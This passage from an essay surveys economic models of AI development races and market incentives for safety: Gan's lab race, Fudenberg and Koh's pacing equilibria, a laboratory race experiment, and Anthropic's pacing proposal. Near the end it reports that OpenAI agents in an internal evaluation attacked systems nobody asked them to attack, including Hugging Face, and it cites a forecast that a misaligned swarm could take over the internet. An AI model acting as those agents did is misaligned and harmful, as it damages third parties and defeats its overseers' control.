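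If private tests are perfect, an early release provides no extra information. In the model it also loses money on average, so two firms acting together would wait. Competing firms may both release early because each wants the head start. Sometimes each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if they expected each other to wait.

Premature release is more likely when the two technologies are similar, as they often are in AI because developers use the same methods. A head start is worth having only if both technologies turn out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe technology will leave the market anyway. Suppose each technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If the two are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that both are safe. If they are always either both safe or both unsafe, the chance is 80%, so a head start is more likely to be worth having.

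Similarity can also have the opposite effect. When two firms' technologies are alike, each firm can learn about the safety of its own from the other's release. If private tests are poor, firms acting together would sometimes both release early to learn. Competing firms each prefer to let the other go first, so only one releases early, or neither does. For a given head start, as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, competing firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other. If that chance is high enough, firms would hold back whether or not they competed.

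Choi and colleagues call the waiting game insufficient entry, but they judge it by the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe AI would do great harm to the public, society may be better off when firms wait for each other than when any of them releases early. Competition reduces caution in one part of this model and increases it in another.

### The prize and the shared danger

Gan's model of three racing labs puts figures on the forces behind a race. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard. The amount it requires is

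*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The contest enters through *κ*, which measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π*, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the calibration, a lab that is a year ahead has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning, so the race is far from all-or-nothing.

For three labs this comes to 0.083, with 0.075 from the contest, 0.005 from the externality and 0.0025 from impatience. A common rule for all three would require only 0.0025, because the labs would take the whole hazard into account and none could get ahead of the others.

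Without the contest, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest remains but each lab counts all of the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33%. The common rule, which removes both forces, lowers it to 6%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to every private benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning.

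If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the contest cannot explain the speed that Gan assumes, however strong it is. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk.

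Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of the number of firms. In Gan's calculation, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the research share is 50% and the risk is 75%. Four labs put all the computing power they do not use for safety into capability research, and the risk rises to 81%. The calculation holds the industry's total hazard constant for a given research share, so the increase in risk comes entirely from faster research.

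In the model, labs can also undo part of a safety improvement by speeding up. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, speed becomes less dangerous, so a month of delay removes less hazard than before and the labs no longer find it worthwhile to keep to the old pace. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, all the computing power they have left, and the risk of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would give a risk of 4%.

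Better safety methods have a similar result. If each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by moving to 61% research, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested, racing labs lose between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk by responding this way.

Part of this response may come from the model's assumption that labs gain nothing from using computing power to serve customers. They can therefore move that power into research at no commercial cost. Real developers need revenue and would lose sales by doing the same. The direction of the response is still plausible, because a developer that feels safer has less reason to wait.

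### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the study. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

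Unsafe play also earned more per round. If both players played safely, each earned 1, and if both played unsafely, each earned 2. If only one played unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect to keep about 7 each from a race of average length, compared with 59 each if both always played safely.

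From the second round on, players facing a maximum risk of 90% still chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, the same as players facing 60%. Those facing 10% chose it 64% of the time. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Yet the researchers calculated that the best simple strategy at 60% is to start unsafely, while at 90% it is to start safely and then copy the other player.

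The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were roughly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This was the clearest pattern in the data, and it fits the idea that one developer's carelessness makes others careless.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safely, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe option. But this result was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn that the patterns do not establish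 causation.

An experiment like this provides only limited evidence about companies. Every participant had exactly one rival, so there was no group working alone to show what competition changes. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, while most worries about AI centre on harm to others. Companies have boards, customers and regulators, and they can spend months on decisions that participants had to make within two minutes. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when doing so leaves them worse off.

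### Adding depreciation

None of these studies includes safety that wears out, and most do not let safety build up in the first place.

| Work | How safety enters | What depreciation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Emery and colleagues | Teams choose it once | A given lead would buy less safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms give it a share of their resources, with no decay | Keeping the risk steady would take a larger share |
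| Polborn | Developers choose restrictions once | The same restrictions would protect less over time |
| Choi and colleagues | Firms choose when to release | Test results would say less about the next version |
| Gan | Knowledge builds up and never decays, with a fixed share of computing power | Knowledge would protect less, and the value of delay would change |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Risk depends on all rounds equally | Early caution would protect less than recent caution |

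Suppose that, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, 20% of each team's safety work stops being effective before its AI is ready. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 0.5 still invests 0.6, because its rival's work decays at the same rate and the temptation to undercut is unchanged. But only 0.48 of that investment is still effective when the AI is ready, so the probability of disaster rises from 40% to 52%.

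Depreciation could also change the competitive pressure in Gan's race. Labs wait because a month of delay adds safety knowledge that protects against later dangers. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only lengthen their exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Safety knowledge that quickly goes out of date has some of the same effect. In a case where each month of safety research produces a quarter less knowledge, racing labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe reaches 89%.

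If safety decays with time, waiting is worth less to a lab because it loses protection in the meantime. If safety instead decays as capability grows, labs have another reason to wait, which the published race model does not include.

### Whether the models assume their conclusion

These models assume a conflict between speed and safety, and critics can object that this is the only reason the models produce one. Safety lowers performance in the first model and takes resources away from speed in another, and a firm that delays a release for safety loses its head start.

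But a developer without rivals faces the same trade-off and resolves it differently. In Polborn's model, a single developer imposes tighter restrictions than two competing developers do. In Gan's, three labs with the same technology produce a risk of 6% under a common rule and 75% in a race. The trade-off is present in both of Gan's cases, so competition accounts for the difference in risk.

The assumption does not determine the results either. Models that share it give different results on whether more rivals increase the danger and whether information about rivals reduces it, and in one of them competition can make firms wait too long. The assumption also has a basis in practice, since Anthropic moved engineers from products to security.

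The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of the effect. If customers pay enough for safer systems, some safety work helps a developer compete, and models that treat such work only as a cost will exaggerate how much of it developers cut. Gan's figures compare the forces in one assumed scenario and cannot be used to estimate how far real developers have reduced their safety work.

The historical case that researchers often cite is also ambiguous. During the Second World War, some physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Racing seems to have overridden caution here, but rivalry with Germany cannot explain all the unnecessary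 risks the project took, because Emery and colleagues point out that it kept taking them after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Data on AI developers themselves would be better evidence, but the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that direct studies of safety investment are lacking. To test the view, researchers would need to know how much developers spend on safety and how that spending changes when a rival pulls ahead.

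## The view that markets reward safety

A developer whose model gives bad advice or leaks private data can lose business to a rival with a better record. People who hold this view expect this risk to make competing developers spend more on safety than they otherwise would. If they are right, competition raises *a*, the private value of safety in the simple model.

Much of the market reward for safety could come from businesses that build products on a model, because they lose money when it fails. Insurers could add to that reward by charging lower premiums when accidents are less likely, so the risk of a future loss becomes a cost today.

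### From the provider to its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines the business case in detail with a model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider's does not.

The model has four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, counted in training examples, *n*.
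2. It bargains with each of the *m* firms over an access fee, *t*. Its bargaining power, *φ*, lies between 0 and 1.
3. Each firm can add *k* safety examples of its own, for instance from private data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, *q*, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Each firm's protection depends on the total *k* + *n*^*ρ*. The exponent *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples transfer to the firm's own tasks. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples protect a firm as much as 10 of its own. But unlike a firm's own examples, which help only that firm, the provider's examples help every firm.

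Accidents add *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* to the cost of each unit a firm sells. Here *b* is the accident cost of a model with no extra safety training, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces it. If *β* is 1, doubling *k* + *n*^*ρ* halves the accident cost.

Firms compete in safety because fewer accidents mean lower costs. A firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Customers don't compare safety records in this model, since the accident cost already includes any loss of reputation.

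Let *A* be the profit a firm gains when its cost per unit falls by one, and *λ* the price of one of its own examples. The firm keeps adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves, which happens when

*k* + *n*^*ρ* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

If the provider has already done more than this, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise, when the provider does more, the firm does less by the same amount. This saves the firm money, and the provider recovers part of the saving through the access fee. Because one example helps all the firms, the provider's return grows with its number of customers.

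### A numerical case

Suppose there are six firms whose products are moderately similar, with *γ* at 0.4 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *β* is 1, and *ρ* and *φ* are both 0.5. Each example costs a firm 1 and the provider 0.5, and each firm pays a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model. There are a million consumers, *b* is 0.001, and other costs are 0.2 per unit.

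Each firm then wants a total of 15. The untrained model counts as 1, so each firm adds 14 if the provider does no further work. The provider does best by buying 8 examples for 4, which raises its contribution to each firm from 1 to 3. Each firm then adds 12 and saves 2. The six firms together save 12, and the provider receives half of that, 6, in fees. After paying for the examples, it gains 2.

If the provider could collect the whole saving, it would buy 35 examples instead of 8. Total spending on safety would fall from 76 to 71.5, but each firm would still end up at 15. In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making anyone less safe. Underinvestment would reduce safety if the provider did all the safety training, because the firms would then have no work of their own to adjust.

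Competition among the firms has two opposite effects:

| Situation | Total safety per firm |
|---|---|
| Six firms with unrelated products | 20 |
| Six competing firms | 15 |
| The same six firms, choosing safety jointly | 10 |
| Twenty competing firms | 10 |

The paper's main result in favour of markets is that the six competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they chose jointly. Part of each firm's gain from investing comes from taking sales from its rivals, which firms choosing jointly would not count as a gain. The same was true in the earlier example where safety worked like advertising.

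But the competing firms invest less than firms with unrelated products. Competition gives each firm fewer sales and thinner margins, so it gains less from reducing accident costs. With 20 firms, the total falls to 10, and the provider does all the safety training. With 40 firms, the total rises only to about 10.4. Competition therefore raises the private value of safety compared with a cartel, but usually lowers it compared with a less crowded market.

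The total that maximizes profits plus consumers' gains from cheaper products would be 15.8 for the six firms, slightly above what they choose. This figure leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including that harm, as an appendix does, can raise or lower the best total, because safer products cause fewer accidents per use but are also cheaper, so people use them more.

### Competition between developers

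The rivalry in this model is between an AI developer's customers, whereas the argument about markets is mostly about rivalry between developers. Another appendix sketches a market with several providers. A firm that can threaten to switch pays a lower fee, but according to the appendix, safety investment stays the same. Switching has to be costly, because otherwise providers would undercut each other until none earned enough to stay in the market.

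The sketch may be too optimistic about the providers. If two of them split the six firms equally, each would earn fees from only three and, by the paper's formula, would contribute 1.5 to a firm's safety instead of 3. The firms would make up the difference and still reach 15, but only for problems they can fix themselves. For example, a travel agency can train its chatbot on cancellation rules, but it cannot stop someone from stealing the underlying model.

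At best, then, the paper shows that rivalry between developers need not reduce safety. It does not show that such rivalry increases it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It says that the market agrees.

Celebs Over 50's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a copy of a WIRED report, gives a commercial argument for this view. Amodei, Anthropic's president, says nobody asks for a less safe product. She compares publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker releasing its crash tests, which can help sell a car if buyers learn the maker fixed the problem. She also thinks products like Anthropic's set something like a minimum standard for the rest of the market.

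Competition can also raise safety when developers imitate each other. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and hoped other companies would introduce similar policies. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says that some companies added filters similar to Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests, and that the same principles informed laws in California and New York.

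This is the best evidence that rivals copy safety practices, but it comes from the company that claims the credit. The timing would also fit if all the developers were responding to the same public and political pressure. Not every developer followed quickly, either. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

Developers can also copy each other's weaker safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to delay dangerous development regardless of what rivals did (The Star, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, 2026). TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* quotes the company's rationale that otherwise "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expresses hope that other companies will copy the new policy's public risk reports, but also concern that some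 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Even if a race to the top succeeded, a safeguard would stop winning customers once rivals matched it. Quick copying is good for the public, but it gives developers less reason to pay for the next safeguard.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic is the obvious test of this view because it has marketed itself as the safer choice and has grown very quickly. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credits its focus on safety with helping it win over large companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that this focus has reassured corporate buyers. According to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

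But much of that growth comes from businesses using Anthropic's Claude models to write software and handle office work. The sales figures would look the same if those customers chose Claude only because they thought it was better at the job. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would be odd if Anthropic expected investors to see those costs as profitable.

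Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 business decision makers in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%), rather than safety. A consultant quoted by TechTarget says the leading models are roughly equivalent for most users and that companies therefore choose based on cost, risk and how hard it is to change the way they work. Buyers could still require a minimum level of safety, in which case a developer would gain a lot by reaching that level but little by exceeding it.

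Companies do care about accidents, but they often deal with the risk themselves. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did only simple, rules-based work, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. A developer with safer agents could presumably sell these companies more. For now, they are adding their own protection, as the downstream firms in the model do.

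Experiments with consumers offer cleaner evidence, though on narrower kinds of safety:

- **Data leaks.** In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what the protection was worth, and people who used the personalised service tended to overpay. Real labels rarely guarantee anything, so they may sell for less.
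- **Flattery.** *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want a model again if it had been made more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. They were 5.6 points more likely to want a newer model than an older one. Flattery did not sell, but general quality mattered more.
- **Trust.** In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent (an odds ratio of 1.52 for monthly payments). Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much. If safety builds trust, it may bring in customers without letting a developer charge each one more.

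The federal government, the largest customer to react to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, punished the company for them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours, though it said it had kept the same limits. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The government and consumers were both reacting to a public dispute over how customers may use a model, so their reactions are weak evidence of demand for better testing or monitoring.

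Overall, buyers seem willing to pay to avoid harm to themselves when they can recognise it. None of this evidence measures what they would pay to protect other people.

### Harm that customers do not bear

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which happen often enough for firms to learn what they cost. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

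Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing also says that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That gives the company a private reason to invest in safety. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

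Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, the top of the range that media reports give for Anthropic, and an accident would do $20 trillion of damage. Even if the accident made the company worthless, its owners would bear only a tenth of the harm. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, according to the filing, damages could be so large that the company could not get insurance.

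The paper also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. If extra investment could push a rival out, the reward for investing would jump at the point where the rival left, and a firm forced out would invest nothing. The race models of the previous section assume the opposite, that one winner takes the prize. Both could be right about different kinds of safety, since a developer could work hard on the failures its customers complain about while cutting the work that protects against a catastrophe.

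### Rewards that arrive late

In the four-stage game, everyone chooses once and the market rewards safety immediately. But real buyers take time to learn which products are safe, and that safety may depreciate in the meantime.

In the simple model, suppose a unit of safety saves its developer 3 a year in avoided accidents from the start. It also brings in 1.5 a year from customers, but only after they notice it *T* years later. If they pay for whatever protection is left by then, the customer reward shrinks by a factor of e^(−(*r* + δ)*T*). With *r* at 0.1, the prospect of winning customers raises investment by the following amounts:

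| Delay before buyers notice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One year | 37% | 22% |
| Two years | 27% | 10% |

The market reward is equally strong at both decay rates when there is no delay, but it loses four fifths of its effect with a two-year delay and fast decay. This suggests that markets encourage lasting safety work more than safeguards that developers must rebuild with every new model.

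The result changes if buyers reward a developer's past record instead of its current protection. If customers respond to how safe the products were a year ago, they start paying for a unit of safety a year late but also keep paying for a year after it has worn out. The delay therefore reduces the reward only through discounting, and the boost falls from 50% to 45% at either decay rate.

When a reputation lasts this long, developers still have an incentive to invest, but customers are slow to notice neglect. With δ at 0.7, a developer that stopped investing would lose half its protection in the first year, and its customers would not react until that year was over.

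## The view that rivals can restrain each other

Developers have a reason to be cautious whatever their customers want, because a large enough disaster would end every developer's profits, including those of the one that caused it. On this view, profit-seeking rivals can therefore slow down together without a regulator. Each developer holds back because it expects its rival to hold back too, and to resume racing if the developer itself starts to race.

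### When caution is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a simple version of the race. The players are two countries, but two companies could face the same choice. Each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build it gets a larger prize than the second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss from the added danger.

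Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by

(0.5 − *x*) × (first prize − second prize)

Suppose the prizes are 100 and 20, and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone gains 20 before the shared cost. If the shared cost is 10, each country should accelerate whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if neither had accelerated. If the shared cost is 30, a country with a cautious rival gets 60 by staying cautious and only 50 by accelerating. But a country with an accelerating rival should still accelerate, because it bears the shared cost either way and would get 30 instead of 10. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both Nash equilibria, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

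In a repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can keep both cautious if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and if, until it arrives, the countries earn more when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The second condition is doubtful for companies, since faster development usually gives them better products to sell. The threat also fails if neither side can detect when the other accelerates.

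### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not rely on the doubtful condition. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms' profits grow faster when both race, so only the fear of disaster can restrain the firms.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for two years and then pausing for one adds 2 to its capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *v* between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change.

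There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on the leader's distance from the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate of β times its rival's. Since α is larger than β and development costs nothing, both firms gain when they advance at the same speed.

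Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms with equal capability race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *v*. If they start slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when, if ever, to stop and wait.

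In one of the paper's numerical examples, rescaled to years, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half the full speed of development, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of at least 5% a year.

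A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 10 points, because only the leader's progress halves. Racing remains the better choice against such a rival up to a hazard of 10%.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *v*)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *v*)α | Above 10% | Pacing only |

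The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold as costly as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. The equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning that each firm bases its decision at each date only on the current state.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At an effective hazard of 9%, pacing together is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm and racing together is worth 3.45. Suppose one firm is at the threshold, a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. Racing on is worth 3.45 to it. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing is worth 3.70 if the rival then paces too, but only 3.40 if the rival races on, so the leader's better choice today depends on what its rival will do two years from now.

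Restraint also has to start early. If the hazard is 9% at any distance above the threshold, two equal firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If catching up would take longer, the lost growth and continued danger outweigh the benefit of waiting.

Firms can also base their choices on the whole history of play, for instance by racing forever once either firm stops pacing. If the threat to race is credible, this strategy sustains pacing whenever pacing together is worth more to both firms than racing together. But cooperation is not always safe. If a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and danger reduce it, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

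### What favours pacing

Faster safety progress lets pacing firms advance faster, so they give up less growth. In the example, raising the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. A higher hazard also favours pacing, because firms expect to lose more by racing. Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because a race becomes more dangerous over time and patient firms care more about the later years. If the hazard is the same at every distance, patience doesn't affect the limits.

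Racing can persist even as safety progress approaches full speed if the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance past it. Racing firms then move away from safety so slowly that they stay almost safe for a long time, so the danger of racing shrinks along with the growth it offers. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as firms cross the threshold, racing disappears, because both limits fall to zero.

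By the paper's formulas, racing in the example can then persist no matter how close safety comes to full speed, if each unit of capability above the threshold (a year of full-speed work) adds no more than 4 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If each unit adds less than 2 points, the pacing profile is never an equilibrium.

Rivals may also be unable to see what a developer has built internally. In another version of the model, new capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In the example, with a hazard of 6% everywhere above the threshold, pacing fails if the lag is longer than about ten and a half months. At 9%, pacing is possible with a lag of up to six years, because the danger leaves little to gain from a secret lead.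 Below 5%, firms would not pace even if they could see everything. In the middle range, outside evaluators who report on a developer's internal progress could make pacing possible by shortening the lag.

A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out soon enough to stop as well, so racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, although it is not one under perfect transparency. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster.

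### If developers had to pay for safety progress

When capability outpaces the safety threshold, existing protection loses value, as it does in Gan's appendix on decaying knowledge. But unlike Gan's stock of knowledge, the threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* never falls. A firm that pauses keeps all its protection and gains more every year.

Attackers who keep adapting during a pause would slow that gain. If they reduced the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.4, the limits in the example would rise from 5% to 6% and from 10% to 12%, so firms facing a hazard of 5.5% could no longer sustain pacing.

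The paper's more important simplification is to assume that safety progress is free and continues at the same speed whatever the firms do. It can therefore explain why developers might slow down to let safety research catch up, but not who would fund that research.

Suppose, extending the example, that pacing firms had to spend part of their profits to keep the threshold moving. With a hazard of 9% at any distance above the threshold, pacing would be worth more than racing only if they spent less than 14% of profits this way. With a hazard of 6%, the limit would be about 4%. If the cost of safety rose faster than profits, it would eventually exceed the limit. Firms that foresaw this could not sustain pacing permanently, because it would have to be worth at least as much as racing at every later date.

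Paying for safety progress would also create a free-rider problem, because the threshold protects both firms and each would like the other to fund it. A firm could threaten to race if its rival spent too little, just as it can punish a rival for moving too fast. But safety spending is probably harder to verify than capability, since a developer can count ordinary product work as safety work. On the other hand, firms that could buy safety progress might agree to speed it up, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

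### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about summer 2026. His second is that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

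Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

He defines pacing as developers taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean stopping training. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If he is right, safety progress depends partly on capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the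 same speed at every stage.

The plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

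Amodei does not expect rivals to restrain each other entirely on their own. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulating all the leading American developers the most effective way to pace AI development. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

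The evaluators would carry out the recommendation that follows from the hidden-capability model. But Amodei also says that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up commercial advantage, and in this respect his proposal differs from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile. In that equilibrium, a leader that slows down lets its rival draw level, and the follower never slows down while it is behind. A leader that wanted to pace and keep its lead would need its rivals to slow down while behind as well.

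Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's call for pacing and said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also supported Amodei, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man fully endorsed the plan.

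Musk's alternative would lengthen the time between building a capability and revealing it, which makes pacing harder to sustain. It also would not remove the danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he also wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Such a delay suggests that a developer will accept some disadvantage for the sake of caution, but it is evidence of mutual restraint only if rivals slow down in response.

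### Restraint or a cartel

Many critics think the proposal would protect the companies already ahead. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and therefore need neither permission nor an antitrust exemption. He also disputes METR's independence, citing ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If rivals shared that doubt, METR's reports would do little to reassure them.

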